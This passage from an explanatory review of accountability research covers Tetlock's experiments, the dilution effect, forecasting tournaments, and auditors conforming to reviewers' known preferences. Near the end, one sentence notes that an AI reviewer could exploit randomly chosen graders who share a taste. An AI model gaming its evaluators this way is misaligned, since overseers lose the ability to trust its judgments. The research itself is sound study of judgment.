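The timing also differed from Tetlock's. These students learned about the conversation after writing the essay but before grading it. The warning could therefore have affected how they reread the essay, or only the grade they were willing to report.

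### Later tests

*The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction* (Ruscio, 2000), the closest thing to a retest of the personality study, did not reproduce its gain in accuracy. In it, 112 students used scores from a standard personality inventory to predict how antisocial each of 100 men was. Ruscio modelled the procedure on Tetlock's. Half the students expected to justify their strategy in a taped discussion, though in this study with other participants, and the rest answered anonymously. For each man, the students gave a predicted score and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true one.

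Accountability improved the students' confidence under some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy. Caution alone would produce roughly this result, because the students' ranges were generally too narrow and widening each one a little would have helped.

Better thinking could also have produced wider ranges, because students who consider more ways of being wrong should be less sure of themselves. Ruscio had expected accountability to improve confidence and do little for accuracy. The task also differed from Tetlock and Kim's. Their subjects could look for inconsistencies in a person's replies, while Ruscio's students had to combine two to eight numbers, which depends more on weighting each number correctly than on anticipating objections. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that the gain in accuracy depends on the task.

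Corneille, Leyens and colleagues (1999) returned to overattribution in *Judgeability Concerns*. In one experiment, 80 students heard about someone who had been made to write an essay against either euthanasia or the closing of coal mines. They never saw the essay. The researchers described the writing task as part of a study of either personality or social background. People tend to think that personality explains views on euthanasia and that social background explains views on coal mines, so the description seemed relevant to half the students. It never contained any real information about the writer.

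The sensible answer was the midpoint of the scale, which students could circle if they felt unable to judge the writer's opinion. When the description seemed relevant, only 2 of 20 unaccountable students circled it, compared with 11 of 20 accountable ones. When the description seemed irrelevant, 12 unaccountable and 11 accountable students did. Accountability therefore made students more cautious when they would otherwise have overreached, but not when most were already cautious. If it had made them generally reluctant to commit themselves, more accountable students should have circled the midpoint in both cases.

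In a further experiment, 40 students read an actual essay against euthanasia and were told that it came from either a psychology seminar or a linguistics seminar. They rated the writer's opinion on a nine-point scale, where 1 means completely against euthanasia. When students thought the essay came from the linguistics seminar, those who were accountable were more careful, giving a rating of 3.9, against 2.7 for the unaccountable students. With the psychology seminar, accountability had no effect (2.1 against 2.4). Tetlock had found that advance warning of accountability reduced overattribution when people had an essay in front of them, but here it did so only when the setting made the essay seem less revealing.

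Corneille and colleagues conclude that people control how far they express an uncertain judgment, depending on how far "they feel entitled to do so". On this view, accountability affects which judgments people express, an effect somewhere between better thinking and caution about everything. The accountable students all knew about the interview from the beginning, so the experiments can't show whether telling them later would have worked as well.

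Reading time, unlike self-report, does not depend on what people choose to say. Lerusse cites an experiment by Christensen and Moynihan in which politicians who had to justify their decisions gave the evidence 21% more attention, but were also more likely to interpret it in line with what they already believed because of that requirement. Accountability seems to have changed how they worked without improving it.

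Lerusse then studied 1,291 local politicians in Belgium, who read mixed evidence about primary schools and rated how urgently the schools needed improvement. Again, those who had to justify their decisions paid more attention, but this did not affect the decisions. The order of the evidence made no difference to begin with, so the experiment could not test whether accountability removes primacy effects.

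### The replication record

No one appears to have directly replicated any of Tetlock's three timing experiments by repeating it with the original materials and with groups who learn of their accountability early, late or never. Later authors nonetheless treat the timing condition as established. For example, *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* (2022) states that accountability reduces bias only if people know about it before the task and the bias comes from failing to use all the relevant information.

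Small groups are another reason to repeat the experiments. Tetlock and Boettger's experiments on irrelevant information had ten people in each group, as did two of Corneille and colleagues' experiments. With two groups of ten, a difference is significant at the usual threshold only if it is at least 0.94 standard deviations. Real effects are often smaller than that, so the ones that reach significance will tend to look larger than they are.

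Only the early warnings had a significant effect, but with small groups, two equally effective warnings could easily give that pattern by chance, so it is also risky to conclude that early warnings work and late ones don't. The personality study is more convincing on this point because it compared the early and late groups directly, and the early group did better.

Recent results on accountability in general are mixed. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias in Moral Character Judgments* (2025) reports that neither process nor outcome accountability significantly improved people's moral judgments. It also cites a meta-analysis of workplace performance ratings, in which the effect of accountability varied greatly with whom the raters answered to, whether they had to justify their ratings or only identify themselves, and whether the study took place in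 a laboratory or a workplace.

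## When more thinking gives better judgment and when it gives worse

Accountability can make people think harder and still make their judgments worse. Tetlock and Boettger expected this to happen when only one or two facts are useful and the rest are irrelevant, because people who try to take everything into account will give weight to the irrelevant facts. They tested this using what psychologists call the dilution effect, an error in which a useful fact has less influence on people's predictions when irrelevant facts accompany it, even though it is just as informative as before.

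### Predicting Robert's grades

Their 160 undergraduates predicted the grade point average of a student called Robert. The researchers told them that the Berkeley average was about 3.0 on a 4.0 scale, and to predict 3.0 if they felt they had no useful information. Half read that Robert studied 31 hours a week, and half that he studied 3. Some read only this, while others also read, for example, that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, that he described himself as cheerful, and that he had never dated anyone for more than two months.

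In pretests, at least 80% of students rated each of these extra facts worthless for predicting grades, and another 15 students thought the facts were worthless even in combination. Two more groups read extra facts that did bear on grades. For one group, these supported the study hours (the Robert who studied 31 hours also enjoyed intellectual activities), and for the other they contradicted them (he found most of his courses boring). Half the subjects in every group expected a taped interview with the researchers, and the rest were promised anonymity.

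The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0. It combines the two versions of Robert because the predictions for them were almost mirror images.

| What subjects read besides the study hours | Unaccountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Contradicting facts | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 |

For the Robert who studied 31 hours, accountable subjects predicted an average of about 3.62 when they knew only his study hours, and about 3.11 when they had also read about the tennis. Unaccountable subjects' predictions fell from about 3.58 to 3.32. For the Robert who studied 3 hours, accountable subjects' predictions rose from about 2.38 to 2.89. The irrelevant facts therefore cut the difference between accountable subjects' predictions for the two Roberts from 1.24 points to 0.22. Among unaccountable subjects,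 the difference fell only from 1.15 to 0.63.

The same subjects also judged how likely a psychotherapy patient called David was to be a child abuser, on an 11-point scale with 6 as the average. Some read that he had violent sexual fantasies and a drinking problem, and others that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school. Irrelevant facts, such as an IQ of 110 and a back injury from skiing, moved judgments closer to the midpoint, from 2.35 points away to 1.45 among unaccountable subjects and from 2.55 to 0.45 among accountable ones.

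The subjects' written thoughts suggest how this happened. One accountable subject took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person must be superficial. A third reasoned that someone who plays sports has plenty of energy, which would help. Among subjects who had read irrelevant facts about Robert, accountable ones scored higher for integrative complexity (2.10 against 1.50), and those with more complex impressions made predictions closer to the average (a correlation of −0.46). Among subjects who had read only his study hours, accountability did not raise complexity (1.35 against 1.40).

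### Why caution does not explain the result

A reluctance to say anything extreme is unlikely to explain the accountable subjects' predictions, because it would have kept them close to the average whatever the subjects had read. Accountable subjects who knew only the study hours were no more moderate than unaccountable ones, and those who had read supporting facts made more extreme predictions than unaccountable subjects did. The difference was clearest in the judgments of whether David abuses children, where accountable subjects were 3.65 points from the midpoint and unaccountable ones 2.65.

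The accountable subjects seem to have given more weight to everything they read, which made them worse at telling counterevidence from trivia. Unaccountable subjects who read contradicting facts about David ended up 0.15 points from the midpoint, while those who read irrelevant facts stayed 1.45 points away. For accountable subjects, the distances were 0.25 and 0.45 points, respectively. They reacted to an irrelevant fact, such as a skiing injury, almost as strongly as to evidence against their first impression. The same pattern was weaker in judgments of Robert.

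### Whether dilution is a mistake

The experiment shows that the predictions were inconsistent. If the tennis is unrelated to grades, mentioning it should not change the prediction, so 3.62 and 3.11 cannot both be right. Robert had no actual grades, so the experiment cannot show which predictions were accurate, but 3.62 may be the worse of the two because people often make predictions that are too extreme for the evidence they have.

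Whether dilution improves the prediction of Robert's grade depends on how strongly study time correlates with grades. The best straight-line prediction is the average grade plus the product of three numbers: how many standard deviations Robert's study time is above average, the standard deviation of grades, and the correlation between study time and grades. Suppose the average grade is 3.0, grades have a standard deviation of 0.5, and Robert's 31 hours is two standard deviations above average. If the correlation is 0.3, the best prediction is 3.0 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3.3, which is closer to the diluted 3.11 than to the undiluted 3.62. If the correlation is 0.6, the best prediction is 3.6, so the undiluted prediction is nearly exact and the diluted one is about 0.5 too low.

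Ruscio offers some evidence that a little dilution is useful. In his clinical prediction experiment, the most accurate students were those whose predictions varied moderately from one man to the next. He suggests that dilution offset their tendency to make predictions that were too extreme. But he measured accuracy as the correlation between predictions and true scores, and a correlation stays the same if every prediction is moved halfway to the average. Correcting for extremeness therefore can't explain his result.

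Irrelevant detail can also mislead an editor who only needs to rank submissions, because papers differ in how much of it they contain and so it doesn't soften every verdict equally. A fault in a long paper with handsome figures and a thorough bibliography may look less serious than the same fault in a short, plain one.

Tetlock and Boettger themselves raise another objection to calling dilution an error. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that in ordinary conversation people mention things because they are relevant, so a subject could reasonably suppose that the researchers had mentioned the tennis for a reason. The researchers did warn all subjects that they might not find the information useful. But they also told accountable subjects that the interview would explore what types of information people use to form impressions. This may have suggested that a good interviewee would use a lot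 of information. If so, the wording of the interview caused part of the effect.

They expect dilution to disappear when the extra facts are too remote for anyone to work into a story, and give the example of methane storms on Jupiter. Reviewers seldom get facts like that. Most of what distracts a reviewer looks relevant, and an author may have put it there to impress.

### Too little evidence and too much

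The three errors that accountability reduced in Tetlock's timing experiments all involve using too little of the evidence. People who cling to a first impression neglect what they read later. People who read too much of a writer's own views into an essay neglect the fact that the writer had no choice. People who are overconfident about a stranger's personality overlook the replies that don't fit. In each case, extra thought can bring in the neglected evidence. In the dilution experiment, subjects who knew Robert's study hours already had all the useful evidence, so extra thought could only add noise. Accountability should therefore reduce errors that come from using too little evidence and worsen those that come from using too much.

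The two errors can occur in the same job. A reviewer who recommends a paper after reading only the abstract would probably benefit from knowing that the editor will call. But expecting the same call could worsen the judgment of a reviewer who has already found a division by zero and is wondering whether the good writing makes up for it.

Patil and colleagues cite a related study by Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006), in which people who had to justify their procedures showed the decoy effect. This is the tendency to prefer an option more strongly when a similar but clearly inferior one appears beside it. The inferior option adds no information about the better one, but people can use the comparison to justify choosing the better one.

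Ruscio describes the distinction in terms of scope, which is how much of the available information people consider, and focus, which is how far they rely only on the useful part. He expected accountability to widen scope without sharpening focus, which might make predictions less accurate when useful and useless information were mixed. All his students received two personality scores that predicted antisocial behaviour fairly well. Some also received two more such scores, and others also received three or six scores that predicted it only weakly.

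In Ruscio's experiment, accountability did not make the students less accurate or change how much weight they gave to weak scores. One possible reason is that Ruscio told everyone which scores were weak, whereas Tetlock and Boettger left their subjects to work out for themselves what was irrelevant. If so, labeling weak evidence may prevent accountability from making judgment worse. Ruscio's experiment can't confirm this, because every group had the labels.

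Leaving out the weak predictors improved accuracy more than accountability did. Students' predictions correlated at 0.42 with the true scores when they saw only strong predictors, and at 0.34 when they saw weak ones too. Accountability made their confidence better calibrated only when there were no weak predictors. Even then, their calibration could have been much better. Across the whole experiment, the median student's 75% ranges contained the true score only 38% of the time.

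Ruscio also measured how much each student enjoyed effortful thinking. With three weak scores, the students who enjoyed it more were more accurate than the others, but with six they were less accurate. Researchers can't randomly assign people to enjoy thinking, so something else about these students could explain the difference. Still, it fits the idea that people who enjoy thinking judge better with a little extra material and worse with a lot.

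### When people think harder at all

In their review, Lerner and Tetlock set out the conditions under which accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thought. People must learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion. They must also answer to an audience that has the following characteristics:

- its views are unknown to them;
- it cares about accuracy;
- it cares about how they reached their judgment more than about which judgment they reached;
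- it is reasonably well informed;
- it has a legitimate reason to ask.

Legitimacy matters because people may resist an audience that they think has no right to influence them. According to the review passage Beck read to Tetlock, they may assert their own views more strongly or lose interest in the task. A reviewer who suspects that the editor is asking on behalf of a friend might do either.

Few workplaces meet all these conditions, which helps explain Tetlock's remark to Beck that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He also warned that people who answer to too many audiences can become unable to decide anything. Lerner and Tetlock compiled their list from separate experiments, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit disappears when one condition fails.

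The dilution experiment met most of these conditions for thinking harder. The subjects knew about the interview before they read anything, they did not know what the researchers thought of Robert, and researchers have an obvious reason to ask about an experiment. The subjects did think in more complex ways, but they became worse at telling trivia from evidence. An editor who wants better reviews therefore needs to know about the task as well as the audience, specifically whether reviewers are overlooking useful evidence or being distracted by useless evidence.

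### Justifying the method or answering for the result

The condition about how people reached their judgment rests on comparisons between process and outcome accountability. Laboratory studies have mostly favoured process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared the two in two experiments where subjects judged other people's attitudes. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports that process accountability improved calibration in the first experiment and discrimination in the second, but did not improve accuracy. Discrimination here means how well people's probabilities separate what is true from what is false, which is slightly different from its meaning for reviewers. Process-accountable subjects also used irrelevant information more often, as the dilution experiment would suggest.

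Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought that outcome accountability gives people a reason to do well without showing them how, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player. But Patil and colleagues point out that subjects in process groups usually expected an interview about their reasoning, which may have made them feel that the researchers valued their views. In several studies, including Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's, subjects in outcome groups expected only a cash bonus for good results. The process groups may have done better partly because the researchers seemed to respect them more.

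Most of the studies also had no group that was accountable for neither process nor outcome. Without one, when process accountability beats outcome accountability, researchers can't tell whether the first helps or the second harms. Hoffmann and colleagues included such a group in two experiments, with 144 and 110 participants. Participants learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from four features, such as the length of their legs and the number of spots on their backs. In the second experiment, the poison level was 4*a* + 3*b* + 2*c* + *d*, where each letter stands for a feature scored from 0 to 5, so the levels ran from 0 to 50. The first experiment used a more complicated formula that people tend to handle by remembering similar bugs.

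Participants in the justification groups had to explain 20 of their 250 practice estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them, without knowing in advance which 20. Having to explain did not make them more accurate. In the final test of the first experiment, their typical error was 6.2 points, against 5.5 for participants who never explained or broke down their estimates. In the second experiment, it was 6.2 against 5.8. The second experiment's test results were about eleven times as likely if justification brought no improvement as if it brought one. The only clear effect was that people felt slightly less sure of an estimate just after explaining it.

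Hoffmann and colleagues take this as a sign that process accountability may have looked good mainly because outcome accountability is harmful. Their own comparison is imperfect, though, because all participants earned money for accurate estimates and so had some outcome accountability. Writing an explanation for a stranger is also less daunting than being interviewed. Participants also saw the correct answer after every practice estimate, which may have taught them more than self-criticism could.

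In both experiments, the quality of participants' explanations had almost no relation to their accuracy at the end of practice (correlations of −0.03 and 0.16). This matters to anyone who judges reviewers by their reports, because a person can explain a poor judgment well or make a good one without being able to explain how.

### A ten-month test

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so people had little chance to learn from their mistakes. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared process and outcome accountability over ten months in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The 1,850 volunteers answered up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a given date, and could revise their forecasts until the answer was known.

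All the volunteers first took the same training in forecasting methods, such as checking how often similar events had happened in the past. The researchers then told one group that it would be judged only on accuracy, a second that it would be judged only on the quality of its process, and a third that it would be judged on both equally. Half of each process score came from measures of activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the volunteers' written reasons were and how well they applied the training.

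Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. A forecast of 75% for the outcome that occurs and 25% for the alternative scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The outcome group scored 0.277, the group with both kinds of accountability 0.297, and the process group 0.330. On questions with two possible answers, always giving the right answer a 63% chance would score about 0.277, and always giving it 59% would score about 0.330.

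The difference between individuals was smaller. Forecasters in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but those in the outcome group did better on later ones. More people dropped out of the process group (among those who worked alone, 22% against 14%). If the least committed people left, this would have made the process group look better than it was, so dropout probably doesn't explain the outcome group's advantage.

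Feedback may explain part of this result. The outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group learned how each question had turned out but did not see its accuracy scores until the season ended. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that different guidelines might have served the process group better.

The process group had a fairly good idea of what its raters wanted, since the raters had learned the same methods and the researchers circulated examples of highly rated reasoning. Its members could therefore aim at a known standard, as people in organisations often do. The outcome group had nobody to agree with, because no one yet knew the answers, and in that respect it was closer to facing an unknown audience. The result is therefore better evidence against relying on a checklist than against asking open-ended questions about someone's reasoning.

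Process accountability made people more persuasive. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of the comments they saw from the process group, compared with 8.2% of those from the outcome group. These changes made the readers' forecasts more accurate about 85% of the time, and the average gain in accuracy was similar for both groups' comments.

The tournament also included people who were not accountable at all. Their averaged forecasts scored 0.411, against 0.282 for an outcome-accountable group on the same platform. The difference is large, but the unaccountable forecasters received neither training nor feedback, and Chang and colleagues admit that the groups were not well matched. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the difference, because outcome-accountable forecasters did just as well without training (0.269), but the lack of feedback might. Outcome accountability would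 also be hard to copy in reviewing, because a forecast can be checked within months, whereas an editor may never find out whether an accepted paper was sound.

### Reviews and experiments since then

A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis describes the research as a "patchwork quilt" that will frustrate anyone looking for quick fixes. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* is somewhat more favourable. It reports many desirable effects on people's decisions and behaviour, but cautions that the findings do not always carry over to public administration. The most common effect was that accountable people took longer to decide, which is a sign of effort, but the dilution experiment shows that effort can be misplaced.

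The review groups findings by theme and does not combine them into an average effect. Its supplement, Aleksovska (2019), shows that the search covered journal articles, books and conference papers that mentioned both "accountability" and "experiment". Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, so the published record may make accountability look more effective than it is.

Some later work supports the idea that accountability helps people who would otherwise neglect evidence. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, reports an experiment in which professional regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Participants who were held accountable took longer to decide and had more accurate recall. Accountability also prevented recency bias, the tendency to give the latest evidence too much weight. People with this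 bias neglect what they read earlier, so thinking harder can improve their judgment.

The benefit may not last once the accountability ends. The Mendoza School of Business at the University of Notre Dame summarises a 2021 study of managers whose accountability changed between decisions. Managers who avoided favouring a friend while accountable tended to favour the friend once the pressure eased. Managers who started out unaccountable and favoured the friend kept doing so after they became accountable. The first result suggests that accountability temporarily restrains a bias without teaching people to judge differently. The second resembles the defensive bolstering that Tetlock and colleagues found in people who had already taken a stand.

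The largest recent test, *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026), covered 3,266 managers who rated 17,149 employees at a company. The researchers found no evidence that accountability narrowed the gap between the ratings of white and minority employees. They think neither a small sample nor inattentive managers can explain this. Similar accountability wording did change decisions in an online experiment with hypothetical choices.

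One possible reason is that managers usually know the people they rate. They have probably formed an opinion of an employee long before they learn that they may have to justify the rating, and Tetlock's early experiments found no benefit from accountability introduced that late. Managers also already answer to their own superiors, so a reminder may add little. Unlike managers, the subjects in the online experiment did not know the people they judged, so they were more like the students in Tetlock's laboratory.

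## How professionals judge when they know or do not know what their reviewer wants

The students in Tetlock's experiments expected one conversation with a stranger. Professionals often answer to the same superiors for years and learn their views, so the audience may not stay unknown for long. Auditing is a good field for studying this, because review is part of the job and several researchers have varied what auditors know about their reviewer.

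An auditor checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. Junior auditors record their evidence in working papers, which their superiors review. When a figure looks odd, the company (the client) usually offers an explanation, and the auditor must decide how much to trust it.

Auditors notice what their reviewers like. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman, 2005) studied experienced public-sector auditors and found that they thought reviewers differed substantially in what they looked for. The auditors adapted the content and presentation of their working papers to each reviewer, but were less aware that their own subordinates did the same for them. They have a reason to adapt, because subordinates get better performance ratings when their working papers agree with the reviewer's opinion, according to a finding by Tan and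 Shankar cited in *The Effect of Review Mode and Reviewer Preference on Auditors' Performance* (Duh, Lin and Liao, 2016).

### Trusting, sceptical and unknown reviewers

*The influence of auditors' justification processes on their decisions* (Peecher, 1996) compared auditors under pressure to trust a client's explanations, to be objective about them, or to be sceptical. According to the summary in *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments* (Duh, Chang and Chen, 2007), auditors under pressure to trust the client found its explanation more plausible than the others did, but only if the client had high integrity. When the client had low integrity, the sceptical group rated the explanation no lower than the other groups did. The auditors' judgments therefore depended on the client's integrity as well as on the preferred view.

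In Turner's (2001) *Accountability Demands and the Auditor's Evidence Search Strategy*, auditors assessed whether a client's customers would pay what they owed. Some had a sceptical reviewer, while others had one who worried about auditors spending time looking for evidence against the client's explanations. The second group examined fewer items, and more of their search followed directly from what the client had told them. Auditors who did not know their reviewer's preference generally behaved like those with a sceptical reviewer.

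A 2016 experiment by Duh and colleagues provides figures for the same three kinds of reviewer. The researchers gave 78 auditors from a large accounting firm the file of a company that made game players. The amount its customers owed had changed substantially. The auditors rated whether the client's explanation could account for the change, from 1 (definitely no) to 10 (definitely yes), and listed the evidence they had considered. One group had heard that their manager found the client credible, wanted the work done on time and would ask about excessive hours. Another group had a manager who doubted the client and went through every detail. The third group knew only that their manager would review the work. Half of the auditors expected to defend their work face to face, and half by e-mail.

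| Review | Manager's attitude to the client | Supporting items per auditor | Opposing items per auditor | Rating of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Sceptical | 0.85 | 2.46 | 5.85 |
| Face to face | Unknown | 1.25 | 1.92 | 5.83 |
| Face to face | Trusting | 2.85 | 0.08 | 6.92 |
| E-mail | Sceptical | 0.69 | 0.92 | 5.46 |
| E-mail | Unknown | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.21 |
| E-mail | Trusting | 1.38 | 0.38 | 6.38 |

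Judging from the averages, the thirteen auditors who expected to meet a trusting manager listed 37 pieces of evidence for the client's explanation and one against it, while the twelve who expected to meet a manager with unknown views listed 15 for and 23 against. Each group listed 38 items in total, so not knowing the manager's views changed the mix of evidence more than the amount. Similarly, Tetlock's students had more balanced thoughts when their audience was unknown, but no more of them.

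The ratings varied less than the evidence did. Auditors with a trusting manager rated the explanation about a point higher than the others did. With groups this small, the difference between a trusting and an unknown manager is not significant in either form of review alone. Combining the two forms gives a difference of 1.15 points, about two and a half standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance.

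E-mail review reduced the manager's influence on the evidence auditors listed, partly because they listed less evidence of any kind, but it did not reduce the manager's influence on the rating. The amount of evidence fell by about half for auditors with a sceptical manager and by only a fifth for those with a manager whose views were unknown, which suggests that auditors listed some of the opposing evidence to impress the sceptic. But each form of review had its own training session, so other differences between the sessions could have contributed.

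### What the unknown reviewer contributes

These results fit Tetlock's account, but they do not show that an unknown reviewer makes auditors more self-critical. Auditors learn that scepticism is a professional duty, so they may assume that a silent reviewer wants it, in which case the reviewer's views would not really be unknown to them. In an office where everyone expects reviewers to want quick approval, the same silence might encourage approval.

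One result from 2016 counts against this explanation. After the task, auditors rated from 1 to 10 how much they felt their manager believed the client. The ratings averaged 4.87 for the sceptical manager, 7.05 for the unknown one and 8.72 for the trusting one. So the auditors who knew nothing about their manager seem to have judged like those with a sceptical manager, without thinking that their own manager was sceptical.

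It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the trusting manager. Besides holding an opinion, that manager required auditors to be ready to justify extra hours. An auditor who looks for less counterevidence under such a manager may just be following instructions about how to spend time.

Separating the two effects requires a group that answers to nobody, which the 2016 experiment did not have. The 2007 experiment by Duh, Chang and Chen had both an unaccountable group and a group with an unknown reviewer, 54 auditors in all. But the paper reports only how much pressure these auditors felt, not how they judged the client's explanation.

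Older audit studies compare an unknown reviewer with no reviewer, and Bagley's *Evaluation Apprehension* (2007) reviews several. Johnson and Kaplan found that accountable auditors agreed more with one another and had more insight into their own judgments. Lord found that they were less willing to accept questionable accounting. Tan and Kao found that accountability did not improve performance on a simple task but helped some auditors with a complex one. Duh, Lin and Liao cite other studies in which accountable auditors gave too much weight to irrelevant information, as Tetlock and Boettger's students did.

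None of the three experiments on trusting and sceptical reviewers establishes who was right about the client, so none measures discrimination, the ability to tell true explanations from false ones. Measuring it would require auditors to judge both true and false explanations from clients.

### Learning the partner's view early or late

Audit firms have moved toward reviewing work while it is under way, so subordinates hear their superiors' views sooner. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, tested how this affects auditors' judgments about whether a company can stay in business. Some auditors learned the partner's view before evaluating the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. Those who learned it early evaluated individual items of evidence as more consistent with the partner's view, and their final judgments were closer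 to it.

Both groups knew the partner's view by the time they gave a final judgment, so a wish to please cannot by itself explain why the early group agreed more. The partner's view seems to have affected how auditors read the evidence, just as their audience's politics seem to have affected Tetlock's students when they had time to write. Alternatively, the late group may not have wanted to contradict the evaluations it had already made. Either way, having people assess the evidence before they hear the boss's opinion would reduce the boss's influence.

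In a second experiment, Wilks found that auditors expected subordinates to agree with their supervisors, but did not foresee that hearing the supervisor's view earlier would increase that agreement. A partner who also doesn't foresee this will see no harm in mentioning an opinion at the start.

Professionals can also put in less effort when they know their reviewer's answer. Bagley describes an experiment by Tan, Jubb and Houghton in which some auditors saw their reviewer's assessment of whether a client's inventory had become obsolete. They moved their own assessments toward the reviewer's and put in less effort than auditors who had not seen it. This is close to what Tetlock's model predicts for people who can adopt their audience's opinion.

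Auditors who don't know their reviewer's opinion still form their own, which can bias how they interpret new information. *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* reports that both groups interpreted new information as favoring the option they already leaned toward, though auditors did so less. Accountability similar to a supervisor's review reduced this distortion somewhat among salespeople but not among auditors. Auditors may be so used to being reviewed that expecting another review doesn't affect their judgment.

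### Where a known preference had little effect

Duh, Chang and Chen expected a manager's preference to matter less when the task leaves little room for discretion. Some of their auditors assessed a client's explanation for a sharp rise in its profit margin, which requires considerable judgment. Others checked the client's purchasing controls, a more structured task, after learning that two of 32 orders showed a different price from the invoice. All of them rated how likely the client's explanation was, from 0 to 100, before and after learning the manager's preference.

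In the profit-margin task, auditors with a trusting manager raised their estimates by 7.5 points on average, while those with a sceptical manager lowered theirs by 8.5. In the purchasing task, both groups lowered their estimates by similar amounts (6.7 and 8.7). The researchers conclude that structure protects auditors from their reviewer's influence.

The evidence for this is weak. In the profit-margin task, the auditors who were about to hear from a trusting manager happened to start at 62.5, and those about to hear from a sceptical one at 73.1. This chance gap accounts for two thirds of the 16-point difference in how far the two groups moved, and groups that start apart tend to move closer anyway after reading the same file. Their final estimates were only 5.4 points apart, which was not significant. The gap in final estimates was slightly larger, at 6 points, in the purchasing task, where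 the manager supposedly had no influence.

Gramling (1995), in *The influence of client and partner preferences on audit judgments*, reports a null result with senior staff that deserves more weight. Gramling asked audit managers how far they would rely on work by a client's own internal auditors, and the preference of the partner in charge had no significant effect on their judgments. The preference may have had less effect than in the Duh experiments because these managers were more senior than the auditors there, or because the partner preferred an approach to auditing rather than a conclusion about this client.

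### Performance raters who know the supervisor's opinion

When auditors move toward a partner's view, they may be treating it as evidence, which is sensible because a partner has more experience. To separate learning from conformity, researchers can tell all participants the superior's view and make only some of them accountable.

*The social context of accountability* describes an experiment in which 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, some expected a reward for accurate ratings, and some were not accountable. Half also heard that the supervisor had rated the interviewer negatively. Accountable raters who knew the supervisor's view gave lower ratings than the other groups. Their ratings were also less accurate in elevation, meaning that the overall level was further from the true level. Learning from the supervisor's opinion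 probably does not fully explain the lower ratings, because unaccountable raters who heard the same opinion gave higher ones.

The loss of accuracy depends partly on the supervisor, since following one who was right would have brought the ratings closer to the truth. But a second rater who follows the first provides little check, even when the first is right.

Tetlock's contrast also predicted that accountable raters who had not heard the supervisor's view would think in more complex ways and rate more accurately. In this experiment they showed no measurable improvement in either, although knowing the supervisor's view did harm.

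### Intelligence analysts and the case for trials

Intelligence analysts, like junior auditors, often know what their superiors would like to hear, and those who can get ahead by agreeing have little reason to think carefully. Tetlock and Mellers worry that managers may suppress information and that colleagues who check draft reports may miss errors, either because they think alike or because dogmatic superiors intimidate them.

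Even so, they do not recommend that agencies hide superiors' views. They point out that full independence has its own cost, because analysts who answer only to one another may start writing only for one another. They recommend three steps:

- agencies should be explicit about the strengths and weaknesses of rival accountability systems;
- they should admit how little anyone knows about how accurate their forecasts could be, and develop ways to measure it;
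- scientists should set out the factual trade-offs and leave policy makers to decide whether experiments are worth the disruption.

They want controlled trials before any wider reform because the research shows both good and bad effects, and no theory settles which would dominate in a particular agency. A reform can also look successful when analysts have become more willing to raise alarms but no better at telling real threats from false ones.

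They propose trials in which different forecasting methods compete repeatedly on many kinds of question. Chang and colleagues analysed a tournament of roughly this sort, but it did not vary whether forecasters knew a superior's opinion.

### Ways to keep a reviewer's views unknown

An organisation can choose reviewers at random or rotate them, so that nobody knows who will check a piece of work. This hides the reviewer's views only if reviewers disagree. If nine of a firm's ten partners trust a client, a junior who trusts it too will please a randomly chosen partner nine times in ten. An AI reviewer could exploit randomly chosen graders with a shared taste in the same way. Rotation can also leave reviewers less familiar with the people whose work they review, and Duh, Lin and Liao cite work by Favere-Marchesi suggesting that audit teams perform better with that familiarity.

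Leaders can instead keep their opinions to themselves while others debate in front of them, as in Alexander George's multiple advocacy. Wilks's experiment supports this, since the partner's view distorted auditors' judgment more when they heard it before weighing the evidence. But leaders also reveal their views in other ways. In the 2016 audit experiment, the manager gave no verdict on the sums that customers owed, but a few remarks about deadlines and the client's credibility led auditors to leave almost all the opposing evidence out of the working papers.

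Multiple advocacy is also limited because its advocates already have positions to defend, which makes them prone to defensive bolstering whether or not they know the audience's view. A silent leader may keep them from all arguing for the same side, and so hear better arguments for each side. But the leader still has to do the self-critical thinking that the advocates have little reason to do.

A third arrangement makes people answer to several audiences with opposed views. In theory this should work even if everyone knows those views, because no position will please all sides. In practice people can side with whichever audience matters more to them. Duh, Chang and Chen describe an experiment in which Buchman, Tetlock and Reed (1996) asked auditors how to report on a client facing a lawsuit. Auditors who answered to the client and knew what it wanted chose a clean report, while those who answered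 to a partner known to prefer a report with a stated reservation chose that. Bagley reviews two later studies in which auditors faced preferences from both a client and a partner, and only the client's had a significant effect.

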